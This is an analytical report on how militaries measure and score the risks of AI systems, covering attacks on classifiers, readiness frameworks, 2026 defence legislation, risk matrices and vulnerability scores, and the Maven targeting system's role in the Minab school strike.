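The committee also found that most published attacks assume unrestricted access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have for a deployed Air Force system. That agrees with RAND's conclusion. But the committee noted that attacks developed on substitute models can also work on the real one. It suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably models the enemy would not have seen before a war. RAND's experiment with spare models was discouraging, although those models were all trained on parts of the same small dataset.

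The committee's advice on tuning shows why an official needs separate evidence for each function. A targeting system may need high precision even if it misses more targets, while a surveillance system may need high recall. In the opening example, the detector flags 9 of the 10 launchers, but only 15% of its alerts are correct. A stricter setting might flag 6 launchers and 1 other vehicle, making 86% of the alerts correct. Analysts searching for launchers would probably prefer the first setting, while a targeting cell would probably prefer the second. An attack success rate measured at one setting may differ at the other.

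### Two proposals for deciding when a system is ready

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that developers state what must be true of an AI system before anyone relies on it, and then collect evidence that it is true. The main claim for every system is that it will do what it is meant to do within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones that they can test.

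One such claim for the detector might be that analysts will find at least 8 of the 10 launchers within an hour even if the enemy uses decoys. In the opening example they find only 2.6 on average, so the claim fails. To find 8, they would have to check about 184 of the 207 alerts, three times as many as they can manage. The developers would have to improve the detector, ask for more analysts or make a more modest claim.

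The process has three phases:

- **Prepare:** developers describe the mission and the system's scope, write the claims and decide what evidence each one needs.
- **Establish:** they test the system, fix problems and test again until the responsible people accept the evidence.
- **Maintain:** they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

Because the claims concern the whole system, they can reveal problems that each office might otherwise miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both might approve the robot without considering that a printed pattern could make it move dangerously. A claim that the robot moves safely under attack would give both teams a reason to test for this.

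The framework doesn't set acceptable levels of risk or prescribe how to measure it. Developers could therefore support the claim about decoys by testing only unconvincing ones. A useful claim would have to specify the number and quality of the decoys, and ideally someone other than the developer would choose them.

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) aim to correct *technology readiness levels*, the scale on which the Pentagon rates new technology. It runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked successfully in operation. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also leaves out the quality of the data and whether users understand the system. Browne and Bailey propose five additional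 criteria. The last column applies them to the launcher detector, using a no-strike zone and winter images adapted from the paper's examples.

| Criterion | What an assessor checks | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Behaviour stays within commanders' aims, the law and the rules of engagement | It nominates no vehicles in a no-strike zone |
| Justified confidence | Test results support trust in the system, including under stress | Launchers found with and without decoys |
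| Governance | People oversee the system, track its versions and can shut it down | A named officer can withdraw the model |
| Data readiness | Training and test data fit the mission | Images cover winter as well as summer |
| Human readiness | Users have training and know the system's limits | Analysts keep up with alerts in an exercise |

A system has to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so excellent data can't make up for untrained analysts. In DARPA's formula for its red team, by contrast, the fact that an attack needs few resources can make up for its weak effect. But Browne and Bailey would let commanders with an urgent need use a system that only partly meets a criterion, as long as they know about the shortfall.

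They don't specify the minimum standards or try the framework on a real system. They explain that the standards should vary because a 5% error rate may be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but unacceptable in one that controls a weapon. Security isn't a separate criterion. Evasion would mostly count under justified confidence and poisoning under data readiness, so an assessor would have to combine the results from both to see how vulnerable the detector was. Claims like those Kapusta and colleagues propose, such as that the detector finds 8 launchers despite a stated number of decoys, could serve as the missing minimum standards.

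### New laws and a faster process

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the department to write a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days and to report on threats and countermeasures by 31 August 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The policy has to cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the policy must extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, so impact ratings and authorising officials will probably remain.

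Another provision calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys, with requirements that reflect their costs and benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The department then has to write the framework into its contract rules and its certification programme for contractors, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. To weigh a safeguard's benefit against its cost, someone has to estimate how much it reduces the chance or harm of an attack, an estimate that the Tailoring Guide doesn't require.

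In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace the older framework's checklists and paperwork with more automation and continuous monitoring. This could help with threats that change after a system is approved, provided the monitoring covers the AI model's performance as well as the computers it runs on.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office's staff cut to 46 people. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons makes the head of this office responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Tests in such conditions are the most likely to produce mission metrics, and a smaller staff will probably struggle more to examine many systems closely.

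Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. It aimed to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, sets the same 30-day goal for platforms that offer AI services across the department, not for individual weapons. The draft includes security testing, but the metrics it specifically requires are the times needed to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. An office that reports only those times has an incentive to shorten its tests.

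Two other provisions in the draft would help measure risk. One would require the department to rewrite its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force, and to categorise systems by mission context, autonomy, human involvement and operational consequence. Those categories are close to two of Saltini's three variables: the scope of the AI's role and the level of human control. Testing would have to be proportionate to the risk to the mission.

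The other provision would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses and cases in which an AI system seriously degraded a mission. If an incident required a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The House Armed Services Committee draft also requires annual reports on the number of incidents. To turn those numbers into probabilities, the department would have to record how often units use each system, because 12 failures in 400 missions are much more worrying than 12 in 40,000.

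The full House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Provisions in an early draft often change or disappear before a bill becomes law. A newer text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It has sections on the deputy directors and annual reports of the operational testing office, an alternative route for testing some programmes, and a trial of automated tools that check the security of data in AI systems.

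### Is delay the greater risk?

People who want faster adoption can argue that refusing to authorise an AI system because it is vulnerable can leave a force worse off. In the opening example, analysts who checked 60 of the 1,000 vehicles at random would find only 0.6 launchers an hour. With the detector they find 2.6 even when the decoys work, more than four times as many. The Senate Appropriations Committee is also concerned about delay. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, lists slow buying of innovative technology among the weaknesses that US military operations exposed in 2026.

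Commercial models also go out of date quickly, which leaves less time to benefit from a long test. Suppose a 30-day test would find and completely fix the detector's weakness to decoys. If the force uses the detector at once, there is a 25% chance that effective decoys cut the number of launchers it finds from 9 an hour to 2.6, so it finds 7.4 an hour on average. If the force tests first, it finds 0.6 an hour for 30 days and 9 an hour after that. The table shows the average over the period until a new model replaces the detector.

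| Time until replacement | Used at once | Tested for 30 days first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 158 days | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 365 days | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The test is worthwhile only if the force keeps the detector for more than about five months, or longer if the fix is less effective.

But the calculation assumes that the force is already fighting and that missed launchers are the only harm. In peacetime, a month without the detector would lead to few or no missed launchers, while a test could prevent a failure on the first day of a war. If weapons struck whatever the detector flagged, decoys could lead the force to attack 198 vehicles by mistake, some perhaps with civilians inside, and the force might do better with no detector. Browne and Bailey accept that testing an AI system may require thousands of simulated missions, which can slow deployment, but they think the possible consequences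 of failure in combat justify the testing. Their argument is convincing for weapons, but less so for a supply forecast that clerks check every week.

Requirements can also save time. Kapusta and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to uncertainty about what developers must prove, and expect clear claims and approval steps to speed it up. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to write protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations into the 2027 act. Such rules would delay some systems, but a developer who knew them from the start could prepare the evidence during development.

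The department's existing process allows an official to approve the detector with conditions. Analysts could use it for searches straight away, but not for targeting until testers have finished the trials with decoys.

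## Risk scores and matrices in defence guidance

An official deciding whether to approve the launcher detector for searches, targeting or both would probably like to compare the risks on one scale. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* includes a way to do this. Decision makers can set limits on the scores, but the guide is voluntary and its questions are not meant as a pass mark or an authorisation to operate.

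### How DAGR turns judgements into totals

Assessors sort risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They then work through these steps:

1. They decide what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence.
2. They judge each event to be very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81–100%).
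3. They read a score for that combination from a matrix.
4. They accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and score what remains.
5. They add up the remaining scores under each heading and compare them with limits that the decision maker has set.

In one example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, which falls to 4 when mitigation makes the event very unlikely. These scores are consistent with rating likelihood and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two ratings, and the calculations below are based on that assumption. In another example, three technological risks score 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 7.

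One possible rule that DoD suggests is to accept a system if every risk scores below 6, the scores under each heading total less than 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. Hardly any weapon could meet the last condition, so a targeting cell would have to write its own rule. If a system exceeds the limits, someone more senior decides whether to field it.

DAGR also covers dependencies between systems. Assessors estimate the strength of each dependency as a percentage, multiply it by the first system's total and add the result to the second system's total. Suppose the launcher detector has an operational total of 7 and sends its reports to an early-warning centre with a total of 10. If the dependency is 30%, the centre's total rises to 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 12.1.

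This partly measures the errors between systems that worried Saltini. But the extra 2.1 points reflect the harm that the detector's failures would do to a battlefield search, so they would be the same whoever received the detector's reports. To capture the danger of a false launch report, assessors would have to list it as a separate risk for the early-warning centre and judge its consequences there.

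### Guidance without a published formula

The risk assessment annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists things that can go wrong, the damage they do, the system qualities they affect and possible remedies. For data poisoning, the damage is a higher chance of misclassification, the affected qualities are explainability and reliability, and the remedy is to verify where data came from and remove malicious samples. The annex doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of any risk, and the data poisoning entry is the same whether the system is used in a depot or a targeting cell.

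The annex gives more useful guidance on choosing measurements. Its working group recommends adapting them to the context, such as whether a system records video or takes a single picture. It also lists the difficulty of finding meaningful metrics as a risk, because loose metrics can make a system unsafe and overly strict ones can make it inefficient.

The US Army's AI Layered Defense Framework sorts systems by function. Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, an article by the Army official whose office was developing it, describes three layers:

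- Layer 1 is for tools with broad value and limited potential for harm, such as a navigation app that someone uses to find lunch. They get basic protection.
- Layer 2 is for software with strategic value to fewer users, and gets more protection.
- Layer 3 is for high-value models that the Army cannot allow an enemy to compromise. They get the most advanced defences.

Every protection takes time and money, so this is a sensible way to avoid protecting a system more than it needs, which Swanson compares to putting a bank vault's lock on a piggy bank. But she gives no formula for choosing a layer, and the criteria can conflict. For example, a supply forecast that every unit uses has broad value, which suggests Layer 1, but an enemy who corrupted it before an offensive could do great harm.

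Swanson defines risk as failing to achieve an objective, because the Army has to tolerate some potential for injury. By that definition, a detector that finds every launcher but also leads to strikes on civilian trucks could count as low-risk, unless protecting civilians is one of the commander's objectives.

In Britain, an AI system's risk rating determines who must approve it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also called JSP 936, requires an ethical risk rating for every use of AI. Assessors choose one of five ratings, from minor to critical, based on the risk's impact and likelihood. A command can approve minor risks, but critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.

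The rating covers the risk that remains if controls are "in place and working as intended". That assumption is reasonable for accidental failures but less so for attacks, because an attacker will try to stop the controls from working. The UK Ministry of Defence separately requires an analysis of threats, including those to supply chains and data, and wants the risk owner to know about any remaining vulnerabilities. The risk owner could use that analysis to ask for a second rating that assumes the most important control has failed.

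Outsiders can't check how assessors combine likelihood and impact. The ministry's risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. Another page, *The UK's AI Principles*, gives some of the questions, including how a system might fail, who would suffer, and what would happen if the force did not use the system.

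### Scores for flaws in software

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software flaws to fix first. It rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has four groups of inputs, which IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* lists as base, threat, environmental and supplemental.

| Group | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The flaw | How hard the attack is and what damage it does |
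| Threat | Attackers' use of the flaw | Whether working attack code exists |
| Environmental | The setting | How much the owner depends on accurate data |
| Supplemental | Extra information that doesn't change the score | Whether attackers can automate the attack |

The base score includes damage to the system that contains the flaw and to other systems connected to it. An owner can adjust the score for a particular function with the environmental inputs. Many published scores are base scores only, so they describe the flaw but omit most of what a commander needs to know about the setting.

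OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has developed an AI version called AIVSS. It is for *agents*, AI systems that plan and act through other software. In version 0.8, OWASP calculates the score as follows:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS base score. *F* describes the system around the flaw and is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, how opaque its decisions are, whether it keeps memories and whether it can modify itself. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* reflects the system's safeguards and runs from 1 if they are weak to 0.67 if they are strong.

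In one of OWASP's examples, which is close to data poisoning, an insider corrupts a database that a company's public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a base score of 5.8 (medium). The ten factors add up to 7.5, so with *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1 the result is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9 (high).

### The same poisoned classifier in two functions

Suppose an insider poisons an image classifier that a force uses in two places. At a depot, it counts crates in camera images and orders replacements without asking anyone. In a targeting cell, it nominates vehicles, and an officer has to approve each strike. The attack resembles the one on the public relations database, so both systems can borrow its base score of 5.8. (Neither is quite the kind of agent that OWASP had in mind.)

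The classifier is equally opaque in both places, and it uses surrounding information and connects to other systems in similar ways. These factors add 2 points to *F* in each case. The table adds a third system, which fires without approval, and keeps *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1.

| | Depot, orders by itself | Targeting, officer approves | Targeting, fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
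| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Power of tools | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Other factors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AIVSS | 7.2 (high) | 6.6 (medium) | 7.4 (high) |

The depot system scores higher than the targeting system with human approval, although a targeting mistake might kill people and a depot mistake might mean ordering too many crates. The weapon that fires by itself scores only 0.2 more than the depot system. All the differences in score come from autonomy and tools, because none of the ten factors measures how bad a mistake would be.

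The base score includes damage, but its top rating is "high", so an assessor could give the same rating to a supply network with corrupted orders and a weapon with corrupted targets. CVSS can record possible injury among its environmental inputs, but OWASP's formula starts from the base score, which excludes them. The formula also limits scores to 6.7 when *M* is 0.67, so even the worst possible flaw in a weapon would be rated medium if the assessor judged its safeguards strong.

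DAGR ranks the two functions in the opposite order. If the poisoned classifier has a 30% chance of causing harm in either place, the event counts as unlikely and gets a likelihood score of 2, so only the consequence score differs. A modest consequence at the depot gives 2 × 2 = 4, while an extreme one in the targeting cell gives 2 × 4 = 8. Under the rule that every risk must score below 6, the depot passes and the targeting cell fails.

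OWASP's scheme and DAGR measure different parts of Saltini's proposal. OWASP's autonomy factor is close to her level of human control, and DAGR's consequence scale reflects the scope of the AI's role. An assessor using DAGR would have to account for an officer's approval by lowering the probability, and would need evidence that officers catch the AI's mistakes.

### Problems with multiplying and adding ratings

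The words "modest", "major" and "extreme" form an *ordinal* scale, which ranks consequences without measuring how far apart they are. Replacing the words with 2, 3 and 4 and then multiplying treats an extreme consequence, such as losing a platoon, as exactly twice as bad as a modest one, such as losing a truck, which few people would accept.

Suppose a force defines a modest consequence as the loss of 2–9 vehicles, a major one as 10–49 and an extreme one as 50 or more. Two risks then score as follows:

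| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% (very unlikely, 1) | 60% (likely, 3) |
| Vehicles lost | 200 (extreme, 4) | 3 (modest, 2) |
| DAGR score | 4 | 6 |
| Expected loss | 40 vehicles | 1.8 vehicles |

Risk A is about 22 times as large as Risk B, yet only Risk A passes the below-6 rule. The "very unlikely" band also gives a one-in-five chance the same score as a one-in-a-billion chance. That difference matters greatly for a nuclear accident, which is one reason nuclear risk analysts use event trees with a separate probability at each step.

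The likelihood bands also distort the benefits of safeguards. In DAGR's example, the risk score falls from 12 to 4 when an event goes from likely to very unlikely. That could mean a drop in probability from 80% to 1%, a factor of 80, or from 51% to 20%, a factor of only about two and a half.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can give higher ratings to smaller risks. Typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Military AI may well fit this pattern, with many small errors in supply forecasts and very few false launch reports.

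Adding scores creates a different problem, because it penalises thorough work. DAGR suggests a limit of less than 30 for each heading. An assessor who finds eight risks scoring 4 each gets a total of 32 and has to escalate the decision, while a colleague who overlooks one of them gets 28 and doesn't.

A mean risk score can hide a single severe risk. In the Portuguese military thesis *Risk Evaluation Methodology for AI-enabled Cybersecurity in Federated Mission Networks*, Esteves (2024) rated nine security tools for the likelihood and impact of six types of threat, and charted each tool's mean risk. On a scale from 1 to 16, a tool with one risk of 16 and five of 1 would have a mean of 3.5. A tool with six risks of 4 would have a mean of 4, so it would look more dangerous than the first tool, which is very likely to fail disastrously.

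OWASP advises users to compare severity bands instead of decimals and warns against averaging its scores. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings with equal weight. Acting entirely without approval therefore adds as much to an agent's score as taking instructions in ordinary language. The bands also have sharp cutoffs. A score of 6.9 is medium and 7.0 is high, while 7.0 and 8.9 count as equivalent.

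One response has been to use more elaborate formulas. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) puts likelihood times impact through an exponential function so that severe risks count for more. It then adjusts the score for its setting and uses simulation to show how much the score might vary. This suits rare disasters better than plain multiplication, but somebody still has to choose how steeply the curve rises, and that choice can change how the risks rank.

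### Modelling what the attacker wants

In all of these schemes, an assessor estimates the likelihood of an attack and enters it by hand. *Adversarial risk analysis* instead derives this likelihood from a model of the attacker's choices. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on a company that rents out self-driving cars.

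The analyst first writes down what each attacker wants, what attacks they can carry out and which other targets they could choose, using ranges of values because nobody knows these things exactly. A computer picks one value from each range, works out which attack would serve that attacker best, and repeats the process many times. If the attacker chooses the company's cars in 30% of the runs, the chance that they are the target is 30%. The analyst repeats this for each set of defences, because the method assumes that attackers know which defences are in place.

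In the example, a terrorist group wants notoriety and a criminal gang wants data to sell. Without extra defences, the terrorists expect a 75% chance of fooling a car's perception system and about 25 deaths if they succeed, or 18.75 deaths on average. Attacking a rival company offers about a 50% chance and 22.5 deaths, or 11.25 on average. Adding a module that makes the AI harder to fool lowers the figures for the company's own cars to 15% and 5 deaths, or 0.75 on average, and the rival becomes the better target. (The full model also includes financial damage, the cost of getting caught and the attackers' appetite for risk.)

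This is a quantified example of the threat shifting that NIST described. When attackers attack a rival instead, Camacho and colleagues record a loss of zero, which is correct for the company. An army can't do the same if the other target is one of its own units, so it would have to model both targets and add up the losses.

The company has €3,400 to spend. Its options are a firewall for €1,250, the module for €300, and a package for patching software and detecting intruders for €1,750. The law also requires at least basic insurance. The company can afford 12 of the 16 combinations. The best is the module, the patching package and basic insurance, which together cost €2,300. With this combination, the loss exceeded in only 5% of simulated years falls from €1.32 million to about €60,000.

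Buying all three defences with basic insurance would cost €3,450, which is €50 over the budget. A manager would probably ask how much safer the extra €50 would make the cars. The model could express the added safety in euros, whereas a matrix might show no change.

The method needs a lot of data:

- how often each type of attacker strikes;
- which part of the system they enter through, and how often each defence stops them;
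- how large the losses are when an attack succeeds;
- what the attackers want, what they believe about their chances and what else they could attack.

Laboratory tests can supply some of this. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a classifier under attack was right about 87% of the time without a defence and 93% with one. Camacho and colleagues read these results as a 13% and a 7% chance that the attack succeeds, though a wrong label doesn't always do harm.

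Most of the other numbers come from public sources and from two experts on the team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning. Some of these numbers are weak. For example, the model assumes an average of 32 attempts a year to shut down the company's system, based on the number of American transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022. The number of victims across a country is weak evidence of how often attackers strike one company. The same package came out best when the team varied the owner's aversion to risk by a factor of 10,000, but that doesn't test whether 32 is the right number.

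The company's losses cover money, damaged equipment and time out of service. Deaths count towards the terrorists' goals but not directly towards the company's losses, so a targeting cell would have to add them. It would also need intelligence on an enemy who is trying to hide its intentions. For the launcher detector, analysts would have to estimate what the enemy gains from decoys compared with camouflage or moving the launchers at night.

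### Why simple scores are still useful

Camacho and colleagues admit that their framework is technical and needs intensive modelling, but think the values at stake justify the effort. They are probably right about targeting and early warning. But a force with hundreds of AI tools can't build a model of the enemy for each one. A few officers could fill in a matrix for a stores system in an afternoon, and even a rough score can show which systems deserve a closer look.

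Simple scores also make it easy to find the source of a disagreement. An officer who thinks poisoning is likely can point to where a colleague wrote "unlikely". In the depot example, anyone can see that autonomy adds a full point to *F*. If a clerk had to approve each order, the score would fall from 7.2 to 6.8, which is rated medium. OWASP recommends this kind of restriction when the agent's powers account for most of the risk, because patching the flaw alone would barely lower the score.

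Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same definitions. DAGR lets each group of assessors decide what "extreme" means, so an 8 from a logistics command and an 8 from a targeting cell may refer to very different dangers. Scores can also change when a scheme is updated. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) gives the example of a login page flaw that scores 7.3 (high) under CVSS 3.1 but 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0.

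Assessors could avoid the worst errors by writing the estimated probability and consequence next to each score. A commander may approve a system scored "4" without questioning it, but would be much less likely to after reading "20% chance of losing 200 vehicles". Assessors could also set a separate limit for catastrophic outcomes, as Saltini proposes, and apply it before adding up any scores. They could then reserve adversarial risk analysis for the few systems where a mistake could be disastrous and the force knows enough about the enemy to model its choices.

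## Project Maven and what is measured in wartime use

Risk matrices and models of an attacker's choices both need estimates of how often an AI system fails. Daily wartime use of a targeting system should make such estimates possible. The American system Maven helped choose thousands of targets in Iran in 2026, but most public figures about it measure speed and volume, and very few measure mistakes.

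### From sensor data to a proposed target

Project Maven is a set of algorithms that search satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets. The Pentagon developed it, and US forces usually run it inside Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war. Press reports often call both "Maven".

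In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described what the system did in Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises his account:

1. Maven collected information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellites, drones, electronic communications and other sources.
2. It combined them into one picture of the battlefield.
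3. It identified the friendly unit in the best position to strike a given target.
4. It generated a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions.

People still approved the strikes. The system cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Mistakes can enter at any step. In the first step, an algorithm may label a truck as a launcher. Maven can also propose a wrong target if the database entry for a building is out of date, even when every image label is correct.

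### Accuracy, speed and staffing

In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports these figures. Airwars instead links the figure below 30% to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The difference matters to a commander because a desert can look different for weeks after a storm, even when visibility is perfect.

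The public versions of these figures omit the number of objects in the test and the rate of false alarms. A system that identifies 60% of launchers could still produce more false alerts than analysts can check. The figures are also at least two years old, and the software may have improved a lot since then.

The figures for speed are more impressive. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. He had also said that 20 people at Fort Bragg, using Maven, had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

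If those 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to agree on each decision, each would have 36 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures may come from different settings and some decisions are easy. But a reviewer with 72 seconds can do little more than read what is on the screen. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, an Israeli system, and felt like "a stamp of approval".

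*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. If both counts are right, reviewers may have rejected very few of Maven's proposals. But some strikes probably came from older target lists, and the two outlets may have described the same number differently. Determining how often reviewers rejected Maven's proposals would require a count of those rejections.

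| | Public figure | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | About 60%, or under 30% in bad conditions | False alarms, and results under deception |
| Speed | 1,000 decisions an hour | Time spent checking each target |
| Staffing | 20 people instead of 2,000 | Mistakes made by each team |
| Output | 13,000 targets struck in a month | Targets with outdated records |
| Warnings | None | Share of warnings that staff ignored |

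Even the number of targets struck is a poor measure of mission success. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. By July, the admiral in charge of US forces in the region had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November.

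### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. A UN mission reported 157 deaths.

The failures described in the press began about ten years earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had its own entrances by early 2016. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

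Staff had at least two chances to catch the error. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not exchange the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The targeting software also displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

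The Pentagon also had fewer people to object. Congress had created an office there to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, but Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly lists reduced civilian-harm staffing, outdated intelligence and reliance on Maven as causes (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026).

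It is less clear how much the AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Semafor's sources blame people instead, and that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's language model Claude was reportedly part of the system, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

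These accounts are compatible. If Maven received a record that labelled the school as military and turned it into a strike proposal, the software did what its designers intended, and Palantir could truthfully say that it hadn't malfunctioned. But the system's speed would have made it easier for officials to act on the record without checking it.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, and some of it is second-hand. The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of the uncertainty. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had neither formally released the findings nor directly accepted blame. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp,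 2026). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

### Why a risk metric should include Minab

No published account attributes the strike to an enemy attack on the AI. A metric that counted only attacks would therefore leave Minab out. But investigators can't tell from the ruins of a building whether a hostile act contributed to the mistake. The same strike could have had any of these causes:

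| Possible cause | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody updated the building's entry | The dates and change history of the entry |
| An intruder altered the entry | Access logs that the intruder couldn't edit |
| An algorithm misread recent images | The images, the output and the version of the algorithm |
| Reviewers ignored a warning | A log of each warning and the response |

The press reports on Minab support the first and last causes. The US military could not establish whether it had used AI in an earlier strike. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped to identify them. One strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process,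 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate a failure rate for AI-assisted strikes or compare it with the rate for other strikes.

An attacker could also exploit the weaknesses that caused the accident. Suppose Maven proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which have outdated records, and staff who re-verify a target catch 90% of such errors. If they re-verify every target, they catch 18 errors, and the force strikes 2 wrong targets. If they skip half to save time, they catch 9, and the force strikes 11 wrong ones.

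A commander who looked only at the usual measure of output, the number of targets struck, would miss this. The force strikes 982 targets when it makes the checks and 991 when it skips them, so the commander would conclude that skipping them had helped.

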